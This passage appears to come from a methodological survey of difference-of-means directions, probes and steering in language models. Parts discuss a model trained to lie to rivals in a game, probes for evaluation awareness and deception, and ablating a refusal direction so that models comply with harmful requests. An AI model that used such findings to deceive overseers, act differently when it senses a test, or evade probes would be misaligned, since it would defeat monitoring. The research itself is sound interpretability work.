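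High accuracy doesn't show that a probe has found the target concept, because other features that accompany the concept can often predict it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts without any examples of the target concept, and they still averaged 74% accuracy, against 81% for ordinary probes.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* took more care to separate validity from plausibility. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true. For example, "all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, though its conclusion is false. The dataset contains 1,280 such arguments and pairs each of the 64 combinations of premises equally often with plausible and implausible conclusions, so true validity and plausibility are nearly unrelated in it.

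The validity direction came from these arguments, and the plausibility direction from a separate task in which the models judged single statements true or false. In the two main models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64. Directions from two control tasks, one separating harmful from harmless requests and the other separating broader from narrower terms, had cosines between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction.

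The groups are not as balanced as the dataset, because arguments were grouped by the models' own answers. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it called every valid argument with a plausible conclusion valid, but only 61% of valid arguments with an implausible one. It also accepted about a third of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions. If the four kinds of argument were equally common, 68% of those it called valid would have plausible conclusions, against 33% of those it called invalid. That difference of 35 percentage points would by itself give a cosine of about 0.33 between the measured directions for two concepts that are actually perpendicular and equally strong.

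This can't be the main explanation. When Qwen3-14B reasoned step by step before answering, its errors almost disappeared and the difference shrank to about two points, but the cosine stayed in the same range. Across ten models, the overlap did not differ significantly between immediate answers and step-by-step reasoning.

Steering also provides evidence that the overlap is real. Adding the plausibility vector changed models' judgements of validity, and adding the validity vector changed their judgements of plausibility. In nine of the ten models, this flipped more than three quarters of the answers at one or more layers. Plausibility also tended to bias judgements more in models whose directions were more similar. Part of this may simply be because "valid" and "true" are both words of approval, a connection that the labels in the control tasks don't share. Steering worked only in late layers,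 where the model is close to choosing its answer, which is consistent with this explanation.

The paper suggests that the overlap comes from training data, since most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises. If so, a correlation in the texts the model learned from has become an overlap inside the model, and a balanced dataset can expose it but can't remove it. An intervention can reduce its effects. Adding 1.5 times the difference between the mean activations in the two tasks lowered Qwen2.5-32B's bias from 0.348 to 0.072, on a scale where 1 means that plausibility fully determines the judgement. Accuracy hardly changed. (These figures are a little flattering, because the same measures determined the choice of layer.)

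### When two labels always agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls complete agreement between two labels *perfect aliasing* and shows that it can make a model appear to have lost track of the truth.

The demonstration is a game in which the system prompt, a model's general instructions, gives the value of a secret bit, 0 or 1. An ally or a rival then asks for the bit, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. On the ally trials, where the model is honest, the true bit always matches the answer the game prescribes. A researcher who fits a truth probe on these trials therefore can't tell from the labels which of the two the probe measures.

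The consequence is easy to work out for a difference of means. Suppose that the activations include a vector t when the true bit is 1 and a vector a when the prescribed answer is 1. On ally trials the two always occur together, so the contrast is t + a. On rival trials the prescribed answer is 1 only when the true bit is 0, so the activations for the two values of the bit differ by t − a. Along the ally contrast, that difference is proportional to

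(t + a) · (t − a) = ‖t‖² − ‖a‖²

If a is longer than t, the direction ranks the rival trials in reverse order, even though t is still present at full strength. A contrast built from equal numbers of ally and rival trials, grouped by the true bit, gives ½[(t + a) + (t − a)] = t.

Jayabahu used logistic regression probes and found the same pattern. A Gemma-2-9B model that had learned the game through rewards lied to the rival on every test trial. At its final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, while a probe fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000. An AUROC of 0.006 is nearly perfect separation in the wrong order. The same probe has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, because the two values always add up to 1, whatever the network does.

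Each trial used a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so that the output symbol would not also coincide with the answer. The ally probe did not reverse in two other models, where it scored 0.815 and 0.969. Those models' answers to rivals did not depend on the bit.

Mixed fitting needs labelled examples of lies, which a researcher monitoring a model for its first lie won't have. In this experiment it also used about twice as many examples. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may just read a retained copy of it. Jayabahu also tried a version where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In that version, mixed probes could still reach 1.000 in deeper layers, but no model lied reliably.

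### Thirty-six wordings of one contrast

Work on evaluation awareness has a similar problem with wording. Researchers contrast prompts that announce a test with prompts that suggest ordinary use, but the method has no rule for phrasing them. Devbunova varied the layout of the prompts, while Valentin Noël, in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, varied only the framing around identical tasks.

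Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Each pair gave one difference-of-means direction per layer. Noël scored the directions on 400 other prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of which present tests and half ordinary requests. The score, which earlier studies also used, is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, so a score of 0.2 can mean an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3.

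The table shows three of the pairs for four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All three use the same test framing, which tells the model that human supervisors are watching a trial. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Framing for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
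| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that larger models are more aware of being tested if they chose the first framing, and less aware if they chose the third. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative values.

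Four points are very few for a correlation, so these trends could have been noise. To check, Noël split the scoring prompts into halves 20 times and estimated each pair's trend on each half. The trends from the two halves had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after the Spearman–Brown correction, so they mostly reflect the wording. Positive and negative trends also appeared in two newer families, Qwen3 with six sizes and OLMo-2 with four, although 83% of the OLMo-2 trends were positive.

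The directions also differed. The cosine of 0.37 between different framings, mentioned earlier, is an angle of about 68 degrees. The cosine of 0.9995 within one pair of framings is less impressive than it looks, because every task appears under both framings. Subtraction therefore largely cancels the tasks and leaves mostly the difference between two paragraphs of instructions. Even a direction built from one task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the full one.

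About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings. The test framing accounted for 40%, and the ordinary-use framing accounted for nearly 32%. Averaging over framings would keep the common part and shrink the rest. But the common part might not be awareness of being tested, since six descriptions of a test may share other features.

A low cosine between two directions also doesn't prove that they do different things. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors built from the same datasets but with different types of prompt had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they tended to work well on the same datasets. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a vector built on one benchmark that still steered the model on a second, although it aligned with none of the vectors built on other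 benchmarks.

### How much of the score belongs to the model

Exam marks depend on the student, the examiner and the questions. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, divides the variance of such scores among these influences. The student is the *object of measurement*, and the conditions that could have been different, such as the examiner, are *facets*. If an examiner takes five marks off everybody, the ranking of students stays the same, but favouring certain students changes the ranking and appears in the variance as an interaction between student and examiner.

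In Noël's design the language model takes the place of the student, and the framings and scoring prompts are facets. For scores averaged over k framings and n sets of scoring prompts, the *generalizability coefficient* is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

Here σ²_m is the variance between models. The interaction σ²_mw measures how much different framings favour different models, σ²_mi does the same for scoring prompts, and σ²_res is the residual variance. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the ranking of models doesn't depend on the framings or prompts, and researchers conventionally aim for 0.80.

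Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models made up 0.8% of the total variance, and the coefficient for one framing and one set of prompts was 0.018. The framing interaction was 13.4 times as large as the one for scoring prompts, so adding scoring prompts barely helps. Unlimited scoring prompts would raise the coefficient to 0.021 and unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541, both below 0.80. About nine framings would be enough to reach 0.80 if the models differed by as much as their published scores suggest.

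Unstated details of the processing also mattered. Noël wrote 12 programs that fitted the published description of the method but differed in things like line breaks and which layers counted. The choice of program accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component.

The exact figures are uncertain because they come from four models of one family. The models' share of the variance was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, where the coefficient reached 0.263. The figures also depend on the framings, which Noël wrote for the study rather than sampling from those researchers use. But in all three families, the interaction with framing was larger than the differences between models.

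The same analysis is useful for language model scores, including those used to rank examples for a contrast. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through simulated ratings of 120 short texts, in which three models rate each text five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions. Repeated ratings by one model with one wording agree closely (0.91 to 0.94), but the coefficient for a single rating is only 0.74. Five repeats raise it to 0.78, while four ratings from two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88.

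Averaging the ratings doesn't make them correct, however. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into all the simulated raters, and the analysis counted that preference as part of the real differences between texts. The error became apparent only when Kishore compared the ratings with simulated human ones.

### Surface words and null scores

Noël trained a classifier on 725 word features from the 400 scoring prompts, without any activations, and it separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. The test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, so "choice" was one of the words that identified them, while "write" and "message" indicated ordinary requests. Any direction that responds to this difference in format can score well without representing evaluation.

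Noël then compared published scores for the four Qwen2.5 models with the scores of null directions, which were built from the same questions with randomly swapped labels. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) reported the published scores. Manek's released code contained two prompt layouts and no record of which one produced the results, so Noël tried both. Across the eight combinations of model and layout, the average null score was 70 to 116% of the published score.

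Only three of the eight published scores were more than two standard deviations above their null average, and no model passed under both layouts. The 7-billion-parameter model's score of 0.190 was below the null average under both. The directions may still contain some information about evaluation, but these prompts can't provide convincing evidence of it.

### Two published trends

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that scores rise with size across 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. When Noël subtracted the score that choosing the best layer would produce by luck, the correlation with size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561, so the claim passed this check. It has not been checked with the null-direction test, which would require running all 15 models again.

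Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen models out of their main analysis because the models' results looked anomalous, and they suspected that the models had seen benchmark data in training. In Noël's experiment, small Qwen2.5 models outscored large ones under half of the 36 pairs of framings. The wording of the prompts could therefore have produced such a pattern without contamination, though the experiment doesn't rule contamination out.

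Manek found no steady rise in AUROC with model size across 11 models. In Gemma 2, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion, and in Qwen2.5 it went up and down. Manek also reported that the best layer moved from late in small models to early in large ones, but Noël's reanalysis doesn't support this. AUROC was nearly flat across many layers, so resampling the questions typically moved the best layer across 26% of the network's depth, and in one case across 83%.

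Noël attributes the disagreement about the trend to prompt wording, but that seems doubtful because both groups appear to have used the same 203 contrastive questions. They tested mostly different models and may have processed the prompts differently. Noël's experiment shows that wording can produce either trend, but not that it produced the two reported trends. Two of the released score files also seem to have layers and prompts swapped, and the sign of a published trend depends on which arrangement is right.

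### The wording of deception probes

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much prompt wording matters for detecting deception. For their training examples, they placed the same factual statement after each of two system prompts, such as an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then trained a logistic probe to predict from the activations on the statement which prompt came before it.

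They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different prompts, statements, layers and choices of tokens, and repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. These choices explained the following shares of the variance in the probes' AUROC:

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
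| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Such shares depend on the range of options compared for each factor. The researchers wrote 57 new pairs of prompts but compared only three layers in Gemma. Seven of the pairs were controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking. If the 2,000 probes included those, some of the variance comes from probes that nobody would expect to detect deception.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, which only the prompts vary. A simpler explanation is that the same statement appears under both prompts, so the classes differ only in their prompts. Changing the rest of the text then has little effect on the direction, as in Noël's experiment.

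There is some evidence that the meaning of the prompts matters. The researchers generated test sets for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion and forgery. The probe whose prompt described the kind of deception being tested ranked among the top three on 8 of the 16 sets, compared with about three sets expected by chance, and it beat the default probe on 12.

The best prompt also varied between more realistic tests. On one set, where the model is pressured to lie about facts it knows, the default probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe built from a prompt about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Over ten test sets, the default averaged 0.689, and the best single prompt, chosen on separate examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best prompt for each set raised the average to 0.797, but that choice was based on the test results.

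Wording can also distort comparisons between conditions when researchers fit a new probe for each condition. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B the ally-and-rival game under 14 different system prompts. Probes refitted on the ally trials for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which could suggest that some prompts made the model hide the truth. A fixed probe, fitted once under another prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. In the most extreme case, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986.

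A refitted probe can outperform a fixed one. Jayabahu fitted a probe on the version with a stated bit, and it scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

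## Tests that turn a candidate direction into a finding

A researcher who suspects a confound can correct for it when choosing the examples or by adjusting the calculation afterwards. Each correction depends on an assumption that can fail, and testing whether the network uses the direction still requires an intervention.

### Matching, pairing and crossing

*Matching* means choosing the upper and lower groups so that they have the same distribution of some covariate, a measured feature other than the score. Ranking each source separately, as described earlier, matches the groups on source. To match on length, the researcher ranks the texts within each length bin. This also removes most of the effect of a rater's preference for long texts, because texts in the same bin are about equally long.

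Wide bins remove only part of the confound. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.3, splitting the texts into two bins at the median length raises the contrast's cosine with the property from 0.55 to about 0.87, and ten bins raise it above 0.99. But narrow bins need many texts. Matching can also introduce a new confound. If the only long casual texts in a collection are fan fiction and the only short formal ones are legal notices, the matched groups may differ more in subject than the unmatched groups did.

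Matched pairs, such as a formal and a casual version of each message, cancel out the topic, but any other difference between the versions stays in the contrast. If the formal versions are longer, length is still a confound. Pairing original texts with rewritten ones is also risky, because the direction will partly separate originals from rewrites. Having the same writer produce both versions is safer.

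A *crossed design* includes every combination of the property and the confound, as Devbunova's two-by-two table did for tests and formats. Averaging over many framings applies the same idea to wording. The confound cancels only if the two effects add. If formality adds b to the activations of short texts and b + i to those of long texts, the difference of means is b + i/2, which may fit neither short nor long texts well. A researcher can check this by computing the direction separately for short and long texts and comparing the cosine between the two directions with the split-half cosine within each length.

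### Regressing out length

When the examples already exist, a researcher can regress each coordinate of the activations on length, subtract the fitted values, and contrast what remains. In the linear model used earlier, h = b s + c ℓ + noise, the fitted slope is c + ρb, so the remainder is

h − (c + ρb) ℓ = b (s − ρℓ) + noise

The contrast between the two ends of the ranking then points along b. The correction shortens the contrast by a factor of 1 − ρ² but doesn't change its direction.

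This result holds only if activations change linearly with length. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) show how much this assumption can matter in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*. They recorded a model's activation vector every ten tokens as it worked through a problem, and measured how direct the path of these vectors was by dividing the distance between its first and last points by its total length. Long paths score low simply because they are long. A random walk of N steps ends only about √N steps from its start, so its directness is about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.01 for 10,000.

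Harder problems take more tokens, so their paths look less direct. On 500 competitive programming problems, the correlation between difficulty and directness had a median of −0.73 across six reasoning models. After the researchers subtracted the part of directness predicted by a linear fit on log N, where N is the number of tokens, the median was +0.41, compared with −0.04 for ordinary chat models.

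They also tried three other forms of correction and compared the results with those from log N. The table shows the rank correlations for directness and for how unevenly the path bends.

| Alternative correction | Directness | Unevenness of bending |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in 1/√N | +0.96 | +0.96 |
| Logarithm of the measure against log N | −0.003 | +0.95 |
| Comparison within length bins | −0.62 | +0.50 |

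For directness, two of the alternatives don't reproduce the original ordering at all. The first two alternatives disagree even though both can fit a random walk perfectly, because they weigh deviations differently. A path that is 20% more direct than expected counts the same at any length on a logarithmic scale, but hardly counts on the original scale if the path is long.

Reasoning models differed from chat models under all four corrections, although the size of the gap varied. The second measure gave a more consistent ordering, but its median for reasoning models ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 depending on the correction, and it still varied with length after the main correction. Gjølbye and colleagues recommend reporting both raw and corrected results and checking whether the residuals still depend on length.

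A contrast direction needs the same checks. Earlier we saw that very short and very long comments occupied separate regions of an embedding space, both away from the centre, and a linear regression on length can't remove that pattern. Regression can also remove too much. If formal writing involves full sentences and polite openings, some of its extra length is part of formality, and regressing out length removes some of the formality too.

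### Projecting out a length direction

Another option is to build a length direction from a second contrast, between long and short texts, and subtract the formality direction's component along it. The music study used this Gram–Schmidt step for pitch and duration. The subtraction removes any real overlap between formality and length along with the confound. If the network's formality and length vectors have a cosine of 0.6, the remaining formality vector points 37 degrees away from the original.

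The correction can make the direction worse even when the two vectors are perpendicular, because a length contrast built from the same texts is confounded too. By the confound formula, ranking by length gives c + ρb, which includes some formality. Projecting out c + ρb leaves a vector perpendicular to it, but the researcher wanted one perpendicular to c. With ρ = 0.3, the angle between the formality direction and the true b changes as follows.

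| Effect of length compared with formality | Angle before projecting out | Angle after |
|---|---|---|
| Five times as large | 56° | 3° |
| Equally large | 17° | 17°, on the other side |
| One fifth as large | 3° | 56° |

Projecting out length helps a great deal when length dominates, but it ruins the direction when length hardly matters. A researcher can avoid this by estimating the length vector from texts with the same formality rating, or from the same texts cut at different points.

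A direction perpendicular to c gives readings that don't change with length, so this correction suits probes. It is less likely to work for steering, because the network may extract length along a different vector, and adding the corrected direction can still change the value it extracts.

### What steering and ablation establish

*Ablation* is the counterpart of steering. It removes a direction from the activations while the network runs, and the researcher checks whether the behaviour disappears. For a direction u of length one, the edit is

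h′ = h − (u·h − m) u

where m is the average projection over ordinary texts. Setting the projection to zero instead of m would push the activations to an unusual place, because their centre lies far from the origin.

Steering tests whether moving along a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on that direction. Arditi and colleagues found that adding their refusal direction made chat models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones. If ablation has no effect, the network may not use the direction, or it may have another way to produce the behaviour.

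A confounded direction can pass a steering test. Suppose the contrast is b + ρc, where b is the direction for formality and c is the direction for length. Adding it moves the activations along b, so the text may well become more formal. It also makes the answers longer, and a judge who favours long answers may rate them as more formal even if nothing else has changed.

Successful steering also doesn't identify a unique vector. If a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with a weight vector β, adding v has the same effect as adding v + n for any n perpendicular to β, and in 4,096 dimensions there are many such vectors. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on two models and five traits, and found that geometrically distinct vectors produced equivalent behaviour. Steering works, according to the paper, but behaviour alone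 doesn't show which direction carries the meaning.

Measuring the projection instead of the text is an even weaker test, because adding a vector automatically raises the projection onto it. A reading taken later in the computation can also mislead. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered reasoning models along vectors for mathematical concepts. In one test, the internal reading moved in the intended direction, but a judge comparing the texts called them the same in 95 to 98% of cases.

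### Random directions as a control

Adding any large enough vector to a network's activations disturbs the network, and the disturbance alone may change the behaviour under study. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) shows why a steering test needs more than one random direction. It steered a model towards and away from a category labelled "social", at several strengths. At strength 16, a random direction lowered the category's share by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with that random direction, steering towards the category raised the share by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8, so steering towards looks stronger. Compared with no steering, the changes are about +17 and −24 points, so steering away looks stronger. Because the experiment used only one random direction, we can't tell whether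 a typical one would also have lowered the share.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used more demanding controls to test contrastive activation addition, Rimsky and colleagues' difference-of-means method. Across 109 settings, the contrast vectors moved behaviour towards the target by an average of 0.124 on new data. Three kinds of control vector had average effects close to zero: vectors of the same length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and vectors that disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the contrast vectors did. The third control is the most useful because vectors of equal length can disturb a network to very different degrees.

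Comparing a direction with random vectors can't expose a confound. Gao and colleagues standardised their steering effects against random vectors of equal length, repeating this with five random draws. The average effect was 4.94 with the original answer letters and 0.00 when the letters' meanings were reversed, and the choice of random vectors changed these figures by less than 0.2. The directions easily outperformed the random vectors even though they tracked the answer letters. Finding a confound requires a test in which the confound and the property would produce different results.

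In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part*, vectors built against a single collection of generic mathematics and applied at high strength made the model write text in which about 94% of the words were connectives such as "so", "therefore" and "let". Random directions didn't do this, so the effect was specific to the vectors, but they produced a style of derivation rather than the intended concept.

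Other experiments compare directions by how strongly the network responds to them. In preliminary work on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, researchers built contrast directions for English versus Mandarin, Python versus Haskell, and male versus female, using 30 matched prompts per class. In an early layer, they rotated the activations of other prompts towards each direction, keeping each activation's length constant, and measured how far the activations moved in the second-to-last layer.

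Small rotations in random directions had little effect, as if later layers suppressed them. Rotations along the contrast directions produced a strong response at much smaller angles than rotations in random directions did. Directions from sparse autoencoders behaved much like random ones. The random directions were differences between the activations of random web texts. They are a fairly tough comparison because such differences favour the axes along which activations normally vary. The result held when the researchers changed the layer, the measure of response or the kind of perturbation.

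This is good evidence that the network responds differently to the contrast directions than to arbitrary ones. It is weaker evidence of what the directions represent, because the main experiments perturbed layer 2 of Gemma and Llama, where the difference between English and Mandarin may be mostly in the tokens.

### Steering into unrealistic activations

Strong steering can also push activations outside the range the network normally produces. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, using Huang and colleagues' steering method on the protein model ESM-2. As they increased the strength, predicted solubility rose from 0.12 to 0.38, while confidence that the proteins would fold fell from 0.66 to 0.32. At a strength of 0.2, folding confidence had already dropped to 0.60, but solubility had barely moved.

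In one case the model wrote a protein made only of the amino acid glycine. The solubility predictor gave it a score of 0.99, but its folding confidence was 0.35. A researcher who looked only at solubility would have counted this as a success.

The damage was also visible in the activations. Zhang and colleagues standardised each of the 1,280 coordinates by its mean and spread in natural proteins, then added up the squares. The sum averaged 1,226 without steering and fell to 642 under the strongest steering, close to the 604 for random strings of amino acids. The steering method kept the raw length of every activation vector constant, so constant length isn't enough to keep activations realistic.

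They used the same sum to discard bad proteins after generation, keeping only those that scored at least 1,229. At one steering strength, this kept 16% of the proteins steered for solubility. Average folding confidence was 0.647 among those kept, compared with 0.401 for the whole set, and average predicted solubility was 0.491, compared with 0.404. The filter only selects from the generated proteins, so it helps only if some of them are already good.

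Off-distribution damage can also explain why steering fails. A direction may track a property correctly at normal activations and still produce nonsense when a researcher adds ten times the usual difference. Testing several strengths, and scoring fluency separately from the property, helps distinguish a wrong direction from one added too strongly.

### Benchmarks for detection and steering

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared difference-of-means directions with other methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept they had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it. They tested detection on separate labelled texts. To test steering, they had the models answer ordinary instructions, and a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean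 of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference of means detected concepts as well as any other method, but it steered the model far less well than asking for the concept in a prompt. The trained probe detected concepts equally well but steered less than half as well as the difference of means, which fits the earlier distinction between filters and patterns.

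The detection scores are probably inflated. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that expressed each concept, while the Gemma models wrote the training texts that didn't, so the contrast also captured differences between the models' writing. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. But Wu and colleagues also included harder test examples, in which GPT-4o-mini used a word related to the concept in a different sense. These limit how far a method can succeed by recognising which model wrote the text.

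The steering scores measure how useful the vectors are for controlling a model, not whether they represent the concept. A prompt can draw on everything the model knows about a concept, while steering adds the same vector at every token.

Some properties need more than one direction. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. They drew random points from each method's representation, moved the model's activations partway towards each point, and rated the text it produced. They added a fourth rating for diversity, so a vector that always produced "dog" would score poorly on animals.

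On the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, a single difference-of-means direction averaged 1.04 out of 2 across the concepts. Appapogu and colleagues extended the method by taking the difference in means between every pair of classes, such as cats and dogs, and keeping the main directions among these differences. Points drawn from this subspace, centred on the concept's mean activation, scored 1.59. The centre mattered a great deal, since points scattered around it in all directions still scored 1.39, although this approach did much worse in the other models.

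The table gives the scores for days of the week in the three larger models. The last method fits a curve through the means of the seven days, which suits a concept that models arrange in a circle.

| Method | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Single difference of means | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Differences between all pairs of days | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
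| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single direction because researchers usually add it to the activations, whereas this procedure replaced part of the activations with a point on a line through the origin, far from where activations normally lie. Appapogu and colleagues report that ordinary addition made the output much less varied, and the text often settled on a few items. A single direction can lead a model to mention animals, but it cannot represent the differences between them.

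### What predicts successful steering

Steering results also vary greatly from one example to the next. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used Llama 2 7B to build difference-of-means vectors for 36 multiple-choice datasets about behaviour and personality. They measured how much each vector changed the model's preference for the intended answer. The preference rose on average but fell for about a third of the examples, and that share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

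If later layers applied fixed linear weights β to the activations, adding d would change the output by the same amount, β·d, for every example. Some examples move the wrong way, so the vector's effect must depend on the prompt in a way that no single linear readout can capture.

*Directional agreement* is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the overall vector. If the pairs differ in many directions, the mean difference describes almost none of them. Higher directional agreement and a higher separation index d′ both predicted larger steering effects and fewer examples that steering moved in the wrong direction.

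However, greater agreement doesn't always improve steering. In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun added instructions to the training prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. With some of these prompts, a vector built from just ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector on most datasets, but these vectors steered no better than those from other prompts. The added instructions were probably similar across all pairs, so the differences agreed because they shared that text.

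The thesis also projected activations onto the axis found by linear discriminant analysis, which fully separated the two classes even in datasets where steering worked badly. With 1,000 training examples in 4,096 dimensions, the same method would also separate randomly labelled examples, so the separation doesn't show that the network represents those behaviours cleanly.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extended the work to six models and 38 datasets. Its best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

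SNR = ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖² / (tr(Σ⁺) + tr(Σ⁻))

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two centroids and Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariance matrices within the groups. It had a correlation of 0.76 with steering success, and 0.74 after controlling for either dataset or layer. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio also had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the contrast matched that direction.

The earlier formula for sampling noise explains the second result. With n examples per group, it gives

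cos θ ≈ √(n·SNR / (1 + n·SNR))

for the true ratio, so a higher ratio means a more accurate estimate. But the "true" direction in this formula is whatever the two groups really differ in. A strong length confound raises the ratio, and probably helps the vector to change the output, without bringing it any closer to formality.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used a predictor more directly related to the output. The *logit lens* takes activations from an earlier layer and applies the model's final step, which turns them into next-token predictions. Billa measured how often the correct answer was already the top prediction. Across 24 sets of simple two-answer questions, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the best steering effect, depending on the model. Accuracy was high and steering worked well for questions about continents,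 while for questions about odd and even numbers, accuracy was near zero and steering had hardly any effect.

The predictor distinguishes a missing concept from one that is present in another form. On geography questions, the lens recovered the right answer from Gemma 2 2B at most 28% of the time, but a small trained network recovered it every time. Steering at the middle layer had no effect on facts like these, although the trained network could already find them there. Billa calls such concepts nonlinearly encoded. They might also lie along directions that the output step doesn't read, since the lens tests only one linear readout.

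The high correlations are narrow in scope. The predictor and the steering effect both concern the same single output token, so some relation is expected. Across five more varied sets of questions, the correlation was only 0.18. The method would also need adapting for a style such as formality, which has no single correct next token.

### A protocol for formality

Suppose a researcher claims that one direction in a chat model represents formality and that the model uses it when writing. The numbers below are suggestions, but the researcher should settle on them before looking at any results.

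1. Collect 2,000 texts, 500 from each of four sources, and have two people rate the formality of each. Set aside 600 texts by authors who don't appear in the rest.
2. Sort the other 1,400 into five length bins for each source, which gives 20 cells of about 70 texts. Rank the texts within each cell and take the top and bottom 27%, for a total of about 380 texts in each group.
3. Build a direction at every layer and choose a layer using 200 of the texts set aside. Score the direction on the remaining 400. Then shuffle the ratings within each cell and repeat the whole search 999 times. If the real score isn't among the top 1%, there is no good evidence of a direction.
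4. Project those 400 texts, including the middling ones, and compare the projections with the ratings separately for short and long texts. If the relationship disappears within each length, the direction was measuring length.
5. Ask new writers for 50 messages in four versions each: short and formal, short and casual, long and formal, long and casual. The direction should place the short formal version above the long casual one.
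6. Steer the model's answers to 100 neutral requests in both directions, at a strength chosen on other requests. Repeat this with 99 random directions of equal length, drawn to match the covariance of the activations, and with a length direction. Hold all answers to about 80 words, and have raters who don't know the condition judge formality and fluency separately.
7. Ask for formal letters with the direction ablated, and compare them with letters written under random ablations.

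Step 5 is the most direct test of what the direction represents. The confounded direction in the earlier example, with a cosine of 0.55, would nearly always rank the long casual message above the short formal one. That result would refute the claim here, however well the direction scored in step 3. If the short formal message ranks first for only some writers, the direction may depend on features of style that those writers share.

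The claim about use depends on steps 6 and 7. It fails if random directions or the length direction make the answers just as formal, or if formality rises only when fluency collapses. The researcher can still keep the direction as a probe in that case. If steering works but ablation leaves the letters as formal as before, the direction can influence formality, but the model doesn't depend on it for formal writing.
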